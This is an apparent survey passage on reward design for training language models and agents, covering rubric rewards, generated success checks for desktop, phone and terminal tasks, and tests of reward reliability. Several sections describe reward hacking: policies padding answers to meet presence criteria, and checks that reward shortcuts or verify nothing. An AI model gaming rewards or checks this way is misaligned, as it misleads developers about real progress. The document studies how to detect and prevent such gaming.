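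A little expert time can also be enough for a narrow task. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, the team checked the judge's scores against held-out expert labels. The final reward, which also measured whether the search found the answer, varied within 44% of the groups of sampled rewrites, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. GRPO could therefore learn from many more groups, and search results improved by up to about 6%.

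### Expert-written and model-written criteria

Experts are expensive to employ on a large scale. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse judges do with criteria that models write than with criteria that experts write. It contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, such as pairs in which the worse response is longer or better formatted. Expert annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone. Language models then chose the better response with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with the experts' rubric.

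| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would get 50% right, and some judges did worse because the selection favoured misleading pairs. Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' criteria than with their own. This gap was about as large for GPT-5.1 as for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, though newer models may write better rubrics. Generating more rubrics didn't help.

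The model-written criteria often missed what the request called for. Across five generation methods, they covered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and for every method, more than half of the generated criteria matched none of the experts'. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%.

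In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, model-written rubrics did slightly better than the physicians', probably because the model had a reference answer. Without one, its rubrics did 2.8 points worse than the physicians', a gap in the same direction as RubricBench's. The gap in training is much smaller than in RubricBench, probably because most groups of responses are easier to rank than pairs chosen to mislead. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model's criteria guided revisions of creative and other writing about as well as human-curated ones, although they were tested as advice to a writer, not as a reward.

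### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric loses its effect as the policy improves, because a criterion that every response in a group meets no longer affects the GRPO update. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria during training. Its policy, based on Qwen3-4B, writes eight video scripts for each request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 looks for a remaining difference in quality and writes a new criterion about it. A judge rescores the same scripts before the policy is updated. Criteria that still distinguish the scripts stay, and at most three change at a time.

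For one request, all eight scripts contained the required story elements. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. A script that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure got zero, because that ending left the supernatural events unexplained.

| Rubric used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, separate for each request | 72.0 |
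| Fixed, shared by all requests for a type of video | 72.8 |
| Changing, with new criteria about desired qualities | 74.0 |
| Changing, with new criteria about flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria about flaws separated the scripts more often than criteria about desired qualities. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the final scripts, which could have inflated the gain. To check this, people also compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method produced each one. Most raters preferred the changing rubric's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

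*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) instead adds criteria one at a time. Every 100 steps, a new criterion receives half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the responses in pairs on each criterion, and a response's reward is the weighted share of comparisons it wins. In creative writing, training with a fixed rubric stopped improving the policy within a few hundred steps, while this method kept improving it past 1,000. Professional annotators preferred the resulting model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

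### The case for rubrics over an overall score

Rubrics have three claimed advantages over a judge's overall score: people can inspect them, they can suit the particular question, and they can adapt.

People can read the criteria before training starts, and with explicit scoring they can also see which criterion lowered a reward. Implicit scoring worked better for Gunjal and colleagues, but it doesn't provide this information, because the judge returns only a rating. The judge can also fail to follow the criteria. In one RubricBench case, the judge noted that both responses failed a mandatory requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five items.

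Evidence is mixed on whether rubrics need to be specific to each question. Gunjal and colleagues found that four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) worked worse than a rubric for each question. But in Tian and colleagues' experiment, a shared rubric did slightly better than separate ones. Motwani and colleagues improved the HealthBench score by 14.6% with 13 general health criteria, added one at a time, and by 13.5% with question-specific rubrics. However, they drew the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which gave them an unusually good starting point. A rubric for a type of task may therefore be specific enough if its author knows what good answers require.

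A criterion can be changed by editing a sentence, without the new training data needed to correct a reward model. However, two other methods of changing rubrics scored below the fixed rubrics in Tian and colleagues' comparison. One came from *DR Tulu* (2025), where it had reduced unwanted behaviour, such as answering with irrelevant code, in a model that writes research reports. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that updating the rubric and the policy together can cause feedback loops and gradual drift in the criteria. A rising reward is also not evidence of progress when the criteria keep changing, so Tian and colleagues measured quality with twelve criteria that stayed fixed.

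### When the parts miss the whole

An answer that meets every criterion may still not be good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising lawyers to assess model-written answers, at three intended levels of quality, to 30 legal tasks. Comparisons between pairs of answers recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores.

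*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, replies that JudgmentBench created the quality levels by prompting, so all aspects of an answer improved together. Real answers differ more in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture that. The review adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers.

Motwani and colleagues found a similar problem during training. When they rewarded a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Their method therefore adds a new criterion at that point.

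A judge can also compare two answers on each criterion. When Motwani and colleagues replaced these comparisons with separate scores, their trained model's win rate against the starting model in creative writing fell from 73.9% to 55.7%, while the improvement on HealthBench fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%. They attribute the difference between the two tasks to their criteria, because a judge can check fairly objectively whether a response lists a drug's side effects but has no clear scale for the quality of a plot.

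### Rewarding presence over correctness

Most criteria ask whether a response contains something. In RubricHub, a widely used training set, 90.2% are of this kind, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A policy can meet them by writing more, even if the additions are wrong or useless. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the usual reward as *recall*, the weighted share of the required content that a response covers. They add *precision*, the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary, and combine the two:

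F = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 1, a padded response with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 gets 0.45, while a shorter one with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.6 gets 0.69. The usual reward would be higher for the padded response.

To decide which sentences are necessary, the method gives each criterion one point and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a quarter of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the judge sets.

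Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward, and GPT-5.4 compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's without a rubric. With the usual reward, it preferred the trained model in only 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub's medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. With precision included, the figures rose to 68.0% and 74.1%, at similar recall. In GPT-5.4's judgement, training with the usual reward had made the responses worse, even though they covered more of the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench results can't rule out the same problem, because that benchmark also scores responses against a rubric.

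*MetaRubric* (2026) addresses the problem within each criterion. Its judge separately scores whether the required content is present, whether it is correct and whether the evidence supports it. Unsupported claims count against the response even if no criterion mentions them.

Ryu and colleagues' precision score still depends on the rubric being complete. If a response includes a correct and useful warning that no criterion covers, the warning lowers the reward, whereas under the usual formula it would not affect the reward.

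## Automatically built success checks for software tasks

Grading against a rubric requires a language model's judgement, but a program can directly inspect the results of some tasks. If an agent has to rename a file, a few lines of code can check whether the file has its new name. A *success check* is a program that inspects the result of a task and returns pass or fail.

Training an agent to operate computers, phones, websites or terminals takes thousands of tasks. Each needs an instruction, a computer in a suitable starting state, and a success check that fits both. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CUA-Gym* that writing these three parts by hand for one task takes hours of expert work, so current systems generate them together. A system that builds the task can also build an example of the finished result and use it to test the check.

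### Separating the builder from the check writer

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes automatically built success checks for an agent that operates desktop software. A *generator* sets up the files and applications and produces two states of the computer, the starting state E₀ and a *reference completion* E\*, in which the task is done. A *verifier agent* writes the check R from the task description. It has access to the resulting state, but not to how the generator produced it.

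The Tencent team took this separation from CUA-Gym. Wang and colleagues explain that when one agent both builds the finished state and writes the check, it tends to test for its own construction steps instead of the task. For example, its script might name a new chart "Chart_final", and its check might then look for that name, although the instruction didn't include it.

A generated task must then satisfy two conditions:

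R(E₀) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1

The check must fail the starting state and pass the reference completion. If it passed the starting state, an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing. If it failed the reference completion, either the check or the completion would be wrong. RLAR required less of its generated checkers, which only had to run and return a number.

CUA-Gym applies the same start-and-finish test and scans the check's code for signs that it verifies nothing. It rejects code that sets a variable such as `chart_verified` to True without computing anything, or that awards points merely because a file exists. After a failed round, the generator receives the scores and an explanation and revises its scripts. The system stops after five rounds, because by then most of the tasks that still fail have ambiguous instructions or no solution.

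### How a bad check passes the start-and-finish test

The test covers only two states, and an agent can leave the computer in countless others. Suppose the file `prices.csv` lists tea at 3, coffee at 4 and cake at 4, and the instruction is "Change the price of coffee to 5." In the reference completion, the coffee line reads `coffee,5` and the rest is unchanged. Consider three possible checks:

- Check A looks for the character 5 anywhere in the file.
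- Check B compares the file with the reference completion, character by character.
- Check C reads the file as a table and requires a price of 5 for coffee and the old prices for tea and cake.

| Final state of the file | Task done? | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Reference completion | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cake costs 5, coffee still costs 4 | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
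| Coffee costs 5, but the cake line is gone | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Coffee costs 5, and every entry is in quotation marks | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |

All three checks pass the start-and-finish test, but only C gives the right result in every row. Check A would reward an agent for editing the wrong line. Check B would penalise an agent for using a spreadsheet program that puts quotation marks around entries when it saves.

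Some systems do use exact comparison. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang et al., 2025) trains agents on simulated databases and gives a reward of 1 only if the final state equals the reference state. It compares states instead of actions because different sequences of actions can complete the same task. Exact comparison works well for cancelling a particular order, where the correct record has only one form. But if the agent also has to write a note, it would reject any wording that differs from the reference.

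The generator and the verifier agent can also make the same mistake, which *UI-Mate* calls a shared "semantic blind spot". Suppose the folder also contains a newer price list, and the user meant that one. If both agents assume the instruction refers to the old list, the reference completion is wrong but still passes the check. Hiding the generator's steps from the verifier agent doesn't help, because both misread the instruction.

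### Wrong completions and alternative completions

The Tencent team therefore re-examines each task in a separate stage. It first splits the check's verdict into one result per requirement, to show which requirement caused a failure. Then it tests the check on two more states.

The *wrong-completion probe* changes a successful state into a plausible but incorrect one, which the check must reject. In the price example, Check A would wrongly accept a state where the price of cake was raised instead of the price of coffee. The *alternative-completion probe* builds a different valid result, which the check must accept. Check B would fail this probe by rejecting the file with quotation marks.

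It can be hard to think of wrong completions that a check might accept. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which a manager asks whether a group of suppliers is meeting its delivery target. The suppliers delivered 78 of 96 orders on time, or 81.25%, and the target is 90%, so the answer is no. The database also contains an 85% target for a different measure. An agent that used this target would also answer no, and a check of the conclusion alone would accept the mistake, so AutoGym's check also requires the correct delivery rate and the 90% target. AutoGym plans such traps before it builds the environment, then calculates the expected values from the finished database.

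Each probe adds only one state, and a language model has to propose that state and label it correctly. If the model wrongly labels an alternative completion as valid, changing the check to accept it makes the check worse.

### Repairs after real attempts

Agents that attempt the task reach states that nobody planned for. An application may save a correct result in an unexpected format, a required file may be missing after setup, or the check may reward a shortcut. *UI-Mate* tries to repair such tasks a limited number of times. A repair can change the environment, the reference completion, the check or, if the goal is ambiguous, the instruction. The repaired task must pass the start-and-finish test and both probes again, and the system undoes changes that fix one problem but create another. Developers can also keep each shortcut they find as a regression test that later versions of the check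 must reject.

CUA-Gym finds faulty checks by comparing two verdicts on the same attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tries each task several times. After each attempt, the check scores the final state of the computer, and a vision-language model judges the final screenshot against a list of criteria. The check can read exact values in a file, while the screenshot may show that a chart has no axis labels. If the two average verdicts differ too much, the check goes back to its writer.

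Language models had already reviewed the tasks and removed about 3,100. Another 1,278 were removed based on the attempts, leaving 32,112. Roughly 12% of the tasks that passed the start-and-finish test therefore failed a later filter. Some of these were removed because they were unclear, impossible or too easy, so 12% isn't the share of tasks with bad checks.

Training on a sample of the remaining tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 54.5% to 62.1%. A much larger model improved from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, whose websites were not used in training, the gains were 3.7 and 2.0 points. Neither benchmark uses the generated checks, so they must have rewarded real progress often enough to be useful. Wang and colleagues ran the largest experiments only once, so the exact gains are uncertain.

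### Phone apps, terminals and puzzles

*PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) builds working imitations of 34 Android apps and derives each task and its check from the same app content and database. It admits a task only if everything the instruction mentions exists in the app, the app supports the required actions, and the result appears in the agent's answer or in the database. In one task, the agent must find "Project Group" in an imitation of the messaging app QQ and mark it as a favourite. The check passes if the table of favourites contains an entry of type "group" with the number 4. An agent that marked every group as a favourite would also pass. A wrong-completion probe could expose this kind of error.

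People test the finished apps for faults in their main functions. The team generated 7,936 tasks and audited a set of 120 for use as a benchmark.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modifies existing terminal tasks to make them harder, easier or just different, aiming for tasks that the current agent solves about half the time. A language model rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and software environment together. The system admits a task if it passes static checks and the reference solution passes the new tests. Wu and colleagues state that this condition certifies the task's internal consistency. Checking the reference solution alone is weaker than the start-and-finish test, because tests that accept everything would also accept the reference solution. The system needed 291 attempts to obtain 100 tasks.

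*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) generates reasoning puzzles instead of software environments. A language model writes one program that creates puzzles at five levels of difficulty and another that checks the answers. A language model then reviews the code for ambiguous questions and loopholes, and the system can revise a rejected puzzle type once. Next, a model tries to solve the puzzles, and its success rate must fall significantly as the difficulty rises. This condition catches a check that accepts or rejects everything, because the success rate then stays flat, but it can miss a check that is wrong only occasionally. Of roughly 800 generated puzzle types, 418 remained.

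He and colleagues also compared rewards based on generated checks with rewards based on generated answers. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, their model scored 65.9% before training, 75.2% after training with generated checks, and 68.8% after training on answers that a language model worked out in words. When the language model wrote code to compute the answers, the score was 74.9%, almost as high as with checks, so most of the benefit seems to come from using code. On a harder version of the benchmark, all three methods scored between 14.2% and 14.6%.

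### How often generated checks are wrong

A check can pass a failed attempt (*false acceptance*) or fail a successful one (*false rejection*). Few studies measure how often generated checks make these errors, and most of the available figures combine the two.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how often such checks are correct. Its system, VeriEnv, had a coding agent build copies of 149 websites and generated about 50 tasks per site, with checks for each task. Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 cases, two students per case. They judged that 90% of the tasks could be done as described, but that only 76% of the checks correctly determined whether the agent had succeeded. Because the sample was so small, the true figure for the checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

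Most of the errors arose when the system reset a website's database and filled it with different random data. A check might then require the name of an apartment that was no longer the cheapest. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the program behind the check detects and fixes such errors. They also argue that the checks remain informative because they follow fixed rules and give reproducible results. But a faulty check repeats its error on every similar attempt.

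Results from Noronha and colleagues suggest that faulty tasks often look like difficult ones. In one set of 350 generated tasks, 57% appeared hard, meaning Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts at each. After repairs, the team kept 280 tasks, of which 39% were hard. The number of hard tasks therefore fell from about 200 to 109, so nearly half of the tasks that first appeared hard probably did so because the environment, the expected answer or the check was wrong. The team also manually reviewed 300 tasks from another generator, Agent World Model, for faulty checks and inconsistent environments, and kept 217.

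Separate error rates would be more useful, because false acceptances do more damage when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a check accepts every success and 5% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the check also accepts about 48 of the 950 failures, so nearly half of the rewarded attempts are failures. If the agent succeeds in 500 attempts, the check accepts only 25 failures, or about 5% of the rewarded attempts.

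### Tasks that leave a trace

This approach works for tasks whose success leaves an observable trace, such as a file, a database entry, an application or system setting, or an answer from the agent. Examples include booking a calendar appointment and repairing a program that has to produce a certain output.

A check of the final state misses any action that leaves no trace in that state. Wang and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence of actions that ends in the same state. For example, an agent might delete a folder and then recreate it. If the task requires the agent to ask for permission before deleting anything, the check also needs a record of the agent's actions.

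Many office tasks leave only part of the evidence needed to check whether they were done well. A presentation, for example, also has to be convincing. For open-ended tasks, AutoGym still relies partly on a language model's judgement.

The system also needs access to the trace and a way to restore the starting state. Commercial apps and websites rarely offer either, so VeriEnv and PhoneWorld build copies. A copy took VeriEnv an average of 83.5 minutes to build and cost $3.60. The copies are incomplete. In an audit of four PhoneWorld apps, the pages whose main functions worked accounted for 73% of the page visits recorded in the real apps.

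Training on copies can still help with real apps. Liu and colleagues gave two agents the same total amount of training, one only on real apps and the other with half of its attempts on the copies. On 150 real-phone tasks judged by people, the agent trained partly on copies succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the other, a difference of seven tasks. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of mostly simpler Android apps, the rates were 83.2% and 77.2%.

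## Testing whether a generated reward ranks behaviour correctly

Designers can test a success check on wrong and alternative completions, for which the correct verdict is known, and other generated rewards need a similar test. A generated reward is *reliable* if it ranks behaviour as the intended objective would, and if the ranking stays the same when someone repeats the scoring or rewords an output without changing its meaning. Designers can test for reliability before training any policy on the reward, and the test usually costs far less than a training run.

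### The regress argument

A simple argument suggests that such tests are impossible:

1. Validating a reward means comparing its rankings with a standard that is already known to be correct.
2. A task that needs a generated reward has no such standard.
3. Therefore nobody can validate the generated reward.

If a standard is built first to test the reward against, that standard needs validating too. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they generated rewards for a racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, because a success metric like Eureka's isn't necessarily easier to write than the reward.

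The second premise is too strong, because people may still be able to judge particular cases when a task lacks a rule that scores every possible behaviour. Ma and colleagues note that most people can recognise a backflip or good sportsmanship, although both are hard to express in numbers. This reply gets weaker as tasks get harder. According to Yang and colleagues, people who evaluate work near or beyond expert level may need a model's help to find the errors, and then someone has to check the model.

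Finding faults in a reward doesn't require a complete standard of correct behaviour. If a reward scores a patch that deletes the program above one that repairs it, the reward is wrong. Some pairs also have a known order by construction. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested Reward-Zero on early and late frames of successful episodes.

Passing such tests doesn't prove a reward correct, and neither does watching a trained agent behave well. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

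An expensive standard can also be enough if people use it sparingly. Suppose an expert judges 200 randomly chosen pairs and the reward agrees on 180 of them. Its agreement on pairs of that kind is then probably between 85% and 93%. Gleave and colleagues suggest consulting a costly true reward R a limited number of times to build a cheap reference reward R_P within a distance ε of it. Any generated reward R̂ then satisfies

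D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, R_P) + ε

If ε is 0.05 and the measured distance to the reference is 0.10, the distance to the true reward is at most 0.15.

Any standard used to check a generated reward could itself need checking, so the process stops at judgements that people accept without further proof. People can validate a reward against these judgements, but the result will reflect any mistakes in them and cover only the kinds of behaviour that people sampled.

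### Accuracy on preference pairs

The most common measure is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better output higher. *RewardBench* (2024) established the usual format for language models, in which each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Random guessing gets half of the items right on average.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving each prompt one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that ranks the correct response above each wrong one 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get 0.8³, or 51%, of the prompts right. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

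A reward model's average score can hide a serious weakness. The best model in the 2025 paper, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 84.1% overall and 98.4% at rejecting off-topic answers, but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u".

One part of the benchmark tests reward models on questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose it gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 4.5. The order is correct, but red beats green by 0.4 while green beats brown by only 0.1, so training on these scores would mostly teach the policy to say "red".

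The benchmark's own labels also depend on judgments by language models and people. Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate, and people checked a sample. People checked every mathematics item by hand. A reward model that makes the same factual errors as the two language models would have those errors scored as correct.

### False positives and false negatives

Accuracy can be misleading when a criterion has a yes-or-no verdict. If 90 of 100 answers meet the criterion, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but never catches a bad answer. Measuring two error rates separately avoids this problem. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, and the *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of good answers that it rejects.

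An answer that meets the criterion passes with probability 1 − FNR, and one that doesn't passes with probability FPR. On average, meeting the criterion therefore raises the reward by

weight × (1 − FNR − FPR)

Designers need both rates for each criterion separately, because unequal errors change the effective weights. Here is an invented example:

| Criterion | Weight | FPR | FNR | Effective weight |
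|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is safe | 5 | 50% | 30% | 1.0 |
| The answer has a summary | 3 | 5% | 5% | 2.7 |

The rubric's author meant safety to count most, but with this judge, an unsafe answer with a summary scores higher on average than a safe answer without one.

### Stability under repetition and rewording

A judge that samples its verdicts can give the same answer different scores. Suppose two answers deserve scores half a point apart, and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of half a point. Scoring each answer once ranks them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Averaging four scores for each answer reduces this to about 8%.

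A reward model that always gives the same text the same score can still give substantially different scores to near-identical texts. This is partly because, as Pan and colleagues explain, even a small change of wording produces a sequence of tokens that the model has probably never seen. Averaging repeated scores of the same text doesn't help, because the error is the same every time. A test has to reword the answers and compare the scores across versions.

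Stability tests need no standard of quality, so they can be used for any task. But a reward that gives every output the same score passes them, so they are useful only alongside a test of whether the reward ranks outputs correctly.

### Agreement with people's rankings of trajectories

For robots and game agents, the natural unit to compare is a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of states and actions in an attempt. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks trajectories, the reward ranks the same ones by total discounted reward, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

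σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. This order is sensible, so comparing single trips reveals no fault. But the coefficient can also compare policies with uncertain outcomes. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. If a person disagrees with the reward only on that comparison, their rankings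 of the four options match on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for the reward to match that person's ranking.

The coefficient can be computed without the true reward, and potential-based shaping doesn't change it if the options start from the same distribution of states. In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they were shown the coefficient, a statistically significant improvement, and 82% preferred having it. The study covered only one small test environment.

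Ma and colleagues use a simpler version of the coefficient to discard rewards before training. This saves a lot of time, because fully training a racing agent takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each round trains agents only on the generated reward functions that agree best with the preferences collected so far. A vision-language model then compares the trained agents in pairs, and its choices are added to those preferences. The first round starts with no preferences, so the filter can't help until some agents have finished training. The filter also repeats any systematic mistake the vision-language model makes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

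### Distances between reward functions

Two reward functions can differ in scale or by potential-based shaping and still lead to the same best policy. A useful distance should ignore such differences. Gleave and colleagues proposed *EPIC* (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which first converts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

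The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E averages over them. The added terms cancel any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. For example, suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen and gets a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen. A second reward function adds shaping to the first, with γ = 0.5 and a potential of 0 in the hall and 4 in the kitchen.

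| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | 0.125 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 0 | −2 | −0.125 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.84. After standardisation they are identical, so their distance is 0.

EPIC pairs states at random, so it also compares rewards on impossible moves, such as a jump between distant rooms. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on these moves, which are far from its training data, and proposes a distance called DARD that accounts for how the environment works. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards from a small sample of moves.

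Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances (the name stands for standardised reward comparison) with a stronger guarantee. STARC also ignores differences that average out over what happens after an action. For example, it treats the two earlier rewards for pressing a door button as equal, provided the door opens half the time. It then divides each reward by its size and measures the remaining distance d, which is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that

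L · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · d

where L and U are positive constants. *Regret* is the true reward lost by switching to a policy that the other reward scores at least as high, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. In 49,152 pairs of rewards for small random environments, the distance had a correlation with regret of 0.856 for a standard version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

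The STARC guarantee holds for one environment, whereas EPIC is meant to remain informative when the environment changes. Distances estimated from samples can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, the STARC distance between a reward and its shaped version should have been 0 but was estimated at 0.90, although the estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

All these distances compare a reward with a second one. For a task without a true reward, the second has to be either a reference built from a limited number of hard-to-obtain judgements or another generated reward.

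### Why low error on the data is not enough

A reward with almost no error on its training or test data can still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose one harmful output makes up 1 in 1,000 of the data and has a true reward of 0, while the best output has a true reward of 1. The generated reward is correct for every output except the harmful one, which it scores 2. Its average error is only 0.002, yet a policy that maximises it always produces the harmful output. If that output were rarer in the data, the average error would be smaller, but the policy would be the same.

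A low average error guarantees a small loss for the policy only if the data cover everything the policy might do. If each output makes up at least a share m of the data, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/m on any single output. The policy then loses at most 2ε/m, because the reward may overrate a bad output and underrate the best one. With m = 1/1,000, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. A language model can write so many different responses that no dataset comes close to covering them.

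The bound that Gleave and colleagues prove for EPIC has the same structure:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how much more often a move occurs under the best policies than in the data. When K is very large, even a tiny distance guarantees little. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set can establish accuracy only on its own distribution, and that optimising the reward necessarily moves the policy away from that distribution.

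### Whether the tests predict training results

Researchers have compared reward models' benchmark scores with how well those models perform in use. The simplest use is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues made this comparison for general tasks, and *ToolRM* (2025) made it for models that call software tools, using its own benchmark, FC-RewardBench.

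Other studies trained policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared its benchmark, CARE, with the multilingual M-RewardBench. *R-Align* (2026) compared the accuracy of judges' verdicts with a score that also accounts for their stated reasons. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each.

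| Test of the reward model | Use | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| FC-RewardBench | Best of 32 | 0.84 on average |
| M-RewardBench | Training | weaker than 0.32 |
| CARE | Training | above 0.77 |
| Accuracy of verdicts | Training | 0.37 |
| Verdicts and reasons | Training | 0.95 |
| Several versions of ranking accuracy | Training | below 0.4, sometimes negative |

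General accuracy predicts best-of-N results well but training results poorly. The high correlations for training come from papers that introduced the measure themselves, so they need independent confirmation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) needs it too, because it reports that its own benchmark correlates much better than others with both best-of-N and training results. The figure for verdicts is low partly because all the judges scored between 73% and 76%, which left little difference in accuracy to correlate with anything.

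*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse training results. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better chat model, and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. In an extreme case reported by Feng and colleagues, training Llama-3.1-8B with Skywork-Llama, the leader on RewardBench 2, cut the language model's score on the GSM8K school maths problems from 60.5 to 11.3. The reward model wasn't the only cause, since training with hand-picked rewards also lowered the score, to 42.4.

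### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) analyses the *reward variance*, which is how widely the rewards spread over the answers the policy is likely to write. Suppose one reward gives four answers 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The two are equally accurate because they rank the answers in the same order, but the first has 900 times the variance.

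Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

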